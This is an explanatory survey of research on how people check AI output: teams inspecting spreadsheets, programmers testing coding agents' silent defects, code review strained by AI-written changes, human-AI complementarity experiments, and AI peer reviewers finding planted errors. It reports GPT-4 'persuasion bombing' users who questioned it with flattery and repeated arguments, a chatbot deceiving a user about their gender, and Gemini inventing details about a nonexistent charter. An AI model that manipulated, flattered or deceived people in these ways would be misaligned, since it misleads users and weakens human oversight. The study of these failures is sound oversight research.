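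Having more people check the work helped more than the software did. In an earlier experiment by Panko, students working alone found 63% of errors, and teams of three who pooled their results found 83%. If the three had missed errors independently, they would have found 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%. They fell short because some errors are hard for everyone, though the teams made most of their gains on errors that individuals found difficult. The team members didn't need to discuss the work to get this benefit. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) estimated that pooling the results of three people who had worked separately would have corrected 81% of errors.

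### Asking the AI to defend its answer

A person working alone with a chatbot has no colleague to ask and may question the chatbot instead. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse an imaginary company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management and her colleagues recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies to consultants who questioned its analysis.

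GPT-4 usually responded with more arguments for its original recommendation, starting with statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of greater care, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of arguments, calculations and claims to credibility. Kellogg and her colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

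The education technologist Stephen Downes objected that the researchers had used a 2023 model and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to stand by its recommendation. Walsh describes the model's replies in more detail than their effect, and doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds because of them.

There is a more general problem with questioning the author of an analysis, which doesn't depend on how one old model behaved. A check is informative only if it tends to turn out differently for right and wrong answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong. When challenged, it stands by 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If it stands by an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong is

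(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 29%

The challenge has reduced the checker's doubt by one percentage point. Now suppose the checker repeats the calculation separately, and this confirms 95% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones. When the two results agree, the chance of an error falls to about 4%. (All of these rates are invented for the example.)

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the familiar reply in which a chatbot agrees that it was wrong, often before making another error. If it would have agreed just as readily when challenged on a correct answer, the user can't use its apology to judge the original answer.

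In the returned-items task, an AI that had misunderstood the question could recount the units and get 5 again. Filtering the orders for November returns and counting the different products would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the AI's interpretation. Walsh likewise reports advice to check facts outside the chat. Questions to the AI can still be useful if they produce something the checker can inspect, such as the name of the column it used or the table it counted from.

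Asking for more explanation can also make an answer longer, and people may mistake length for quality. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions that GPT-4 gave the consultants large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't requested. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that people who rated chatbot answers tended to reward length, formal structure and numerous references, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. One evaluator marked down an answer as too brief, although the researchers considered it clear and complete.

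In another case, the researchers asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about passengers' rights when a bus is late, while Le Chat, a French chatbot, used 386. Someone who has just read the longer answer may be less likely to suspect that it left anything out. Oliveira and colleagues cite separate work by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer answers increased people's confidence even when the answers were less accurate. Their own study did not vary length while keeping the content the same, and it had only three evaluators, all from the research team.

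## Programmers checking a coding agent's work

A programmer can check an AI's code without asking the AI whether it is right, by running the code on an example whose correct result they already know. Programmers save such examples as tests, which computers rerun automatically whenever someone changes the code. A failed test is hard to overlook, but the tests give no sign of a defect that none of them triggers.

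Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared the two situations. Their 36 participants used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own, to build six small Python functions in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent returned one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect. The silent defects passed the task's automatic checks, while the visible ones failed them and a comment explained what was wrong.

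Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a function only after it passed the checks, so nobody could overlook a visible defect. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done.

### The missing refund

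In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it. For a member who had paid $40 and received a $40 refund, the code would have returned $40 instead of zero.

Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this defect. A test with a cancelled charge would not have exposed it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant had to try a charge together with a refund, or notice the mistake while reading the code. Nine of the 12 participants who received this defect fixed it. That was the best result for any of the six tasks, and the worst was one of 12.

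Overall, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. (One result is missing.) Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got:

| Furthest point reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
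| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Tested for a relevant risk, then recognised and fixed the defect | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

Most participants therefore did check, but their main difficulty in these short tasks was choosing what to test. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. When they produced such evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases.

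The second-round results are consistent with this. Participants went beyond the required checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share who produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%. They may have learned to test more specifically from seeing their earlier results. Practice could also explain the increase, and so could suspicion, since one participant said the results suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". A comparison group that received no results would have helped separate these explanations.

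### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect unresolved, they gave a 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But participants who generally gave high ratings did not check more than those who gave low ratings, so the question works better for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people.

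Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the difference must be time spent making the repair, so another five minutes would not necessarily have led to a fix on the other tasks. Those who succeeded also spent more of their time without typing, presumably reading or thinking, which a measure of diligence based on keystrokes would not have captured.

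More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. This is plausible, since someone who uses an agent every day but misses its silent defects gets no feedback to learn from. With only 36 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

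### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment recalled that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some indication of how long such an effect lasts:

| When the silent defect appeared | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Before that round's visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
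| Straight after it | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with one correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

(The researchers put the overall rate after a visible failure at 40%, or 14 of 35, so the last two rows seem to be one success short.)

The difference between the last two rows was statistically significant (p = 0.046), and it fits the idea that one good result is enough to make people relax. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and if they had resolved one more defect, the p-value would have been about 0.14. Even that figure assumes that the cases are independent, which cases from the same person are not.

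The pattern is also odd. If alertness simply faded, people should have returned to roughly the 39% achieved by those who had not yet seen a failure in that round, but they did far worse. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, because by the second round everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. The result held after an adjustment for task difficulty, but the researchers had to estimate that difficulty from about 12 attempts per task.

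Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right. It justifies a larger experiment, but it is too little evidence for a rule about how long programmers stay alert. The overall figures, 39% before a visible failure and 40% after, give no sign that failures made people more careful in general.

### What a test must do

A satisficing programmer has a reason to stop checking once the tests pass. One participant said of the tests and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". That inference is only as reliable as the tests. In this experiment, the correct code and the code with a silent defect both passed, so participants could not tell from a pass which one they had.

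*ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) sets out four conditions for a test to reveal a defect:

1. The test runs the defective line.
2. The line puts the program into a wrong state, for example by storing a wrong number.
3. The mistake carries through to the final result.
4. The tester can observe the part of the result that is wrong.

*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) points out that an automatic test needs an assertion to meet the last condition. An assertion is a line of code that compares the result with what it should be. A test that runs the billing function and checks only that it returns a number would pass even with the refund missing.

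The hardest task in the experiment shows why running the defective line is not enough to reveal the defect. The function had to merge two classes in the same room if the second started before the first ended. The agent's code also merged them if the second started exactly when the first ended, because it used `<=` instead of `<`.

| Two classes in one room | Correct code | Agent's code |
|---|---|---|
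| 9:00–10:00 and 9:30–10:30 | Merges them | Merges them |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:30–11:30 | Keeps them separate | Keeps them separate |
| 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 | Keeps them separate | Merges them |

All three examples run the defective comparison, but only the last produces a wrong result, because it is an edge case, an input at the boundary of a rule. A programmer could try dozens of ordinary timetables without finding the defect, then find it at once by asking what happens when one class ends just as another begins. It therefore seems sensible to write an example for each boundary in the requirements before looking at the agent's code. One participant did something similar after noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters. The code failed the participant's own test of that requirement.

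### When AI writes the tests

Programmers can ask the agent to write the tests too, but *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that those tests are not independent evidence. If the agent has misunderstood a requirement about refunds, for example, its test may expect the same wrong total that its code produces. The programmer then has to check both the code and the tests.

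Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function should do. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, compared with roughly 2.0 for the people who checked answers about endangered animals against the full article. So the programmers had real trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones, and were not just reluctant to reject them.

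Programmers again did worst on an edge case. A function had to list the numbers that two lists share, each number once. The assertion about it was wrong if a shared number appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed. Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they recognised and 97 seconds on those they accepted. They didn't have to repair anything, so the extra time here went into checking.

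Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not help people check them more accurately. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion did, people were less accurate than with a complete explanation and more confident than with none. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and current models would make fewer mistakes.

A company can also use generated tests to expose defects that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that writes tests for risky changes just before release. When a test shows that a change alters the program's behaviour, an engineer decides whether that was intended, usually without having to read the test. This is easier than deciding whether a whole program is correct. Some of the alarms are false, and automatic filters remove many of these, which cuts the human review load by 70%. Meta has stopped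 severe bugs with this system.

Automatic checks may also reduce the attention people give to tests. When projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that runs checks automatically, reviewers' comments on test code dropped sharply, according to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026). The service may have caught some of the problems reviewers used to comment on, but reviewers can't learn from a passing check which tests are missing.

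### How developers review AI-written code

In most professional software teams, a second person reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. Surveys suggest that people often check AI-written code by running it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running the code. Among the scientific programmers in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% described running the code, 19% reading it and 3% using a set of tests. Company and project records give a better idea than surveys of what reviewers do.

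The most detailed records come from a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 changes made there between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

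| Share of changes with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention for close reading, although reviewers may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

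The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, not by reviewing each change faster. After it set its target, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is evidence in the company's favour, since careless review should eventually lead to more bug fixes. But He and colleagues could not count defects directly, and a silent defect leads to a bug fix only after somebody notices it.

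Evidence from public projects is less consistent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes during 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30% to 37%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The median time from when a change was opened to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't mean that people read more slowly or carefully.

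Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. The same reviewers did not become more lenient towards human-written changes, and a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approvals still rose with experience after accounting for the date and the size of the change. But the agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on.

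Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, drew on the same collection of agents' changes. Of the 33,596 changes they examined, 61% had no recorded review and only 16% showed any human participation. Many human-written changes also get little visible review. In projects that had both kinds of change, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agents' changes and 30.8% of all human-written ones. Their comments differed, however. On agents' changes, 26% of human comments gave instructions to an AI, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

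The trend may since have reversed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' completed changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the usual rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. But for 40% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that person counts as a reviewer, but less if they count as an author checking their own work.

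A change can also have a reviewer and still receive little attention for its size. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects up to June 2026. About 80% of changes without detected AI use had a human reviewer, the same as in early 2024, and the rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. But human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it.

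Reviewers may still have been working as much as before. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate per line would have fallen to about 36% of its earlier level.

AI reviewers also produce comments that people have to read, so they may not relieve this pressure. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per change and 10% more changes after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey at a multinational company in which developers who used AI review found it no easier to keep up.

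## Using AI assistants to help people judge AI output

An AI reviewer that comments on code gives people more to read. AI can also help people make the judgement, by suggesting answers, dividing a hard question into easier ones, or deciding which items a person needs to see. The usual goal is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,957 items, the largest known collection of such tasks. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others tested facts, cultural knowledge or reasoning. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. Three people judged each item unaided, and three more judged it with each of two forms of AI help. The most common answer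 in each group of three counted as the human answer.

### Opportunity and risk

Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3%. These averages don't show whether combining them would help, because that depends on whether they fail on the same items. Shi and colleagues therefore measured two further quantities:

opportunity = share of items where the person is right and the model is wrong

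risk = share of items where the person is wrong and the model is right

The opportunity was 12.7%, so both were right on 62.5 − 12.7 = 49.8% of items, and the risk was 65.3 − 49.8 = 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0% of items. In general, perfect selection beats the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

People and the model tended to fail on the same items. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the model wrong on 0.625 × 0.347, or 21.7% of items. But two models had even more errors in common. On the held-out items, choosing the correct answer whenever either Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave it would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for Sonnet and people. People were especially useful on instructions to household robots. In one group of these tasks, people refused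 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

No real system could be expected to reach the 78.0% ceiling. Suppose every question had two possible answers and a coin toss replaced the human judges. The coin would be right on half of the model's errors, so perfect selection between the coin and the model would score about 83%, even though coin tosses carry no information about the answers. Improving accuracy in practice requires some sign of when to trust each source.

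How many errors people can correct also depends on the tasks chosen. The researchers excluded question sets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so people would have fewer errors to correct in most everyday work. They also accepted sets in which up to a tenth of the reference answers might be wrong, so some apparent human corrections may only reflect mistakes in the answer key.

### A list of answers, or a task in parts

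In one form of help, Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the list and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply take the top answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

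People with the candidate list were right on 61.7% of all items, almost the same as the 62.5% without it. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The reported averages imply the following breakdown:

| | People unaided | People with candidate list |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only the model right (risk) | 15.5% | 10.7% |
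| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| People's accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Perfect selection | 78.0% | 72.4% |

With the list, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Splitting the task had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

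The list often contained the right answer, but people passed over it. On the deception questions, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these conversations, a chatbot told a user that eating disorders were less likely in the user's demographic group, which presumed the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Of the three raters who had a list, two chose the answer that the chatbot had been truthful, although the list also mentioned the contradiction.

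Splitting the task was supposed to direct people's effort to the uncertain parts, but on the cultural questions Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Splitting could also hide a correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after one person and 60 years after another. Gemini had the right name, but the three raters saw only the parts. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

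These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study on the recruitment site Prolific, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Some of the differences in results may therefore come from differences between the participants in each condition.

The assistants also had no access to web search, while the models that supplied the comparison answers could search on the factual and cultural questions. This probably explains much of the worst result, a fall of 26.3 percentage points in people's accuracy on factual questions when they had the list, because an assistant that could search would have listed better candidates. But accuracy with the list also fell by 6.2 points on the deception questions, which mostly required reading a conversation.

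Accuracy improved greatly on some tasks. Both forms of help raised it by more than 30 points on questions, based on legislation and medical sources, about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. An employer who only wanted better answers to such questions would be right to provide the help. To know whether it also helped people catch the model's mistakes, the employer would need to measure their accuracy on those mistakes separately.

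### Studies with better results

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that critiques written by a model, CriticGPT, helped people find bugs in AI-written code. In their review of earlier work, Shi and colleagues note that the critiques improved individuals' performance, but that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. This is a good result if the goal is to help human reviewers, but it falls short of complementarity.

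In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also got a better result from candidate answers. They showed people a model's two most likely answers, but only for questions on which the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Unlike in the later study, the suggestions did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors, possibly because two answers from an unsure model are less persuasive than a list that includes an answer the model firmly supports, even if the list doesn't show which answer that is.

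In an earlier and more influential success, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest without examining them closely.

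That strategy produces real complementarity. Its gain over the model alone is

(share of questions the person knows) × (model's error rate on those questions).

In a hypothetical example, a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and a model gets 15% of those questions wrong. Correcting these errors raises accuracy by 3 percentage points over the model alone. The gain shrinks as the model makes fewer errors on those questions, and this strategy never catches an error on a question the person can't answer.

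Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions of that harder kind, giving each of 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone.

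Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. One explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But the research may have been unlikely to turn up a contradiction. Specialists judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a nonexpert towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

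An assistant might instead supply evidence without an answer. Shi and colleagues report that a 2026 fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Similarly, in the experiment on endangered animals, passages exposed more errors than explanations did. Cognitive forcing is another option, though it did not help the doctors who listened to heart sounds.

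### When combinations gain

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues, it found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In the experiments from 2022 and 2023, there was no significant difference.

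Results varied around this average. Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks that required a decision, but improved it on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

That second pattern makes sense if the person has the final say. Someone who is good at a task can often recognise which suggestions to reject, so even a mediocre AI can add a few answers they would have missed. Someone who is worse at the task than the AI will reject some good suggestions and accept some bad ones. This is discouraging for human oversight, since organisations usually hand a task to AI once it does the task better than most people. But the combination is being compared with whichever of the person and the AI does better alone, and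 one that doesn't beat that standard can still do much better than the person would alone.

### Letting AI decide the easy cases

An organisation can let the AI decide some items and send the rest to people, instead of having it help a person with every item. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out how to divide the items and tested the result on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search online and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of a further $20.

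The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiments took place in 2024. The researchers adjusted its answers with the help of a large set of labelled statements, so that about 80% of the statements to which it gave an 80% chance of being true really were true. If *x* is that chance, an organisation that simply copies the AI's view will be right with probability

max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

The researchers then measured V(*x*), the share of statements that people judged correctly when they saw *x*. A statement should go to a person when V(*x*) is greater than max(*x*, 1 − *x*); otherwise the AI should decide.

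In a first experiment with 1,501 people, V(0.5) was 62%. When the AI had no idea, people did better than its 50%. But they were right about 79% of the time when they saw a chance of 81%, so copying the AI would have been slightly better. The rule came out as sending statements to people when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69. A second experiment tested this arrangement against several others:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
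|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without AI | 68.9% | 48.3 s |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20.0 s |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.)

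Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced modest complementarity. The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and took less than half the human time needed when people judged every statement with the AI's estimate shown. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference to accuracy. This is unsurprising, because an estimate near 50% gives them very little information.

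Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI too little weight. They attribute this mostly to overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Their finding is compatible with the many experiments in which people followed wrong advice, because the same person can follow too much bad advice and too little good advice. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and someone follows it 85% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. That person accepts 85% of its errors, yet scores only 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%, well below the AI. Urging them to trust the AI more, or less, would not solve the problem, because they can't tell which answers to trust.

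People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it was completely unsure about. The researchers estimate that this did little harm to accuracy in their task.

The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody checks the AI's confident decisions. If it accepts statements it rates as 90% likely to be true, one in ten will be false, and those errors will go unnoticed unless the organisation also checks a sample of these decisions. Such errors might be acceptable to a fact-checking website but not to a hospital.

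Shi and colleagues had much less success in choosing between people and AI. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and other settings. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below using only people or only AI, whichever was better. A model's confidence was often a poor guide to its mistakes. On unsafe instructions to household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 tasks where people were right, so a rule based on its consistency left all 39 to the model.

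The fact-checkers in Agarwal's study had a single, uniform task, and there were tens of thousands of labelled examples for tuning the AI's estimates. Most organisations have fewer examples and more varied work. For those that can meet these conditions, dividing the work between people and the AI looks more promising than showing people the AI's suggestions on every item. Results from the Swedish breast-screening trial also support this.

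Better models may leave people little to add. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. It would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

When there are too many documents for people to read closely, an organisation can have several AI systems look for errors and pass their findings to a person. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how many errors such systems find by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. He altered some statements and deleted some important information, then ran the papers through nine configurations of general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools.

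The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. Some errors were hard for all the systems, as was the case for the teams that inspected spreadsheets.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the information about preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, exclusions and experimental manipulations. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A reviewer with a checklist of what a psychology paper should disclose could have found the omission, so people, or a simpler program, may be useful alongside the AI reviewers.

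The 93 measures what the systems found, but a person would still have to pick those errors out of the comments. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, but at a minute each, one paper's comments would take about six hours to read. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong. The papers also had flaws of their own, so a comment that matched no planted error could still be correct. An AI judge decided which comments matched, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions and some of the planted errors by hand.

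Using a different model for a second review may help more than running the same one again. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

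The choice of model matters greatly. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning papers and tested two older models with freely available weights. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and tables. Half of the reviews they wrote from text alone described figures they had never received.

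None of these three experiments measured how many errors people corrected after reading the reviews. They show what AI reviewers can give a human checker, but not how much of it the checker would use.

### A scientist and a team of agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records who caught which errors during real work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three experiments on films of nanoparticles at a large X-ray facility in New York State. A lead agent instructed other agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The sessions totalled more than 50 hours, and the scientist contributed less than 1% of the text exchanged.

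The researchers kept every message and used AI to trace each corrected error from whoever introduced it to whoever caught and fixed it. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. The scientist caught errors made by the agents in about 18% of corrections in the first and third experiments, and in 8% in the second. These figures leave out errors that nobody caught, and they come from one scientist at one facility. Human annotators rechecked a sample of the traced sequences and confirmed between 62% and 86% of them.

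The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the scientist tended to find them in plots. In the third experiment, the scientist set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The program was not applying the setting, and another agent fixed the code. On other occasions, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong structure and that the software had reported orientations where the data had no valid peak.

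The plots let people check the result without reading the code that produced it. They also took far less time to inspect than the agents' messages, which no one person could have read closely while running an experiment.

The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, which were mostly slips. The scientist once gave them the wrong data folder, and another time entered a value wrong by a factor of ten. In the third experiment, the scientist said the team had not yet collected any data, and the lead agent pointed to the files on the disk.

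## Security reports that arrive faster than people can check them

People who maintain widely used software can't control how fast security reports arrive, unlike a scientist who can tell a team of agents to slow down. Anyone with an AI model can search the software's code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and send the maintainers the results.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers access to its strongest models for this purpose. Anthropic also reports vulnerabilities to open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

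| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

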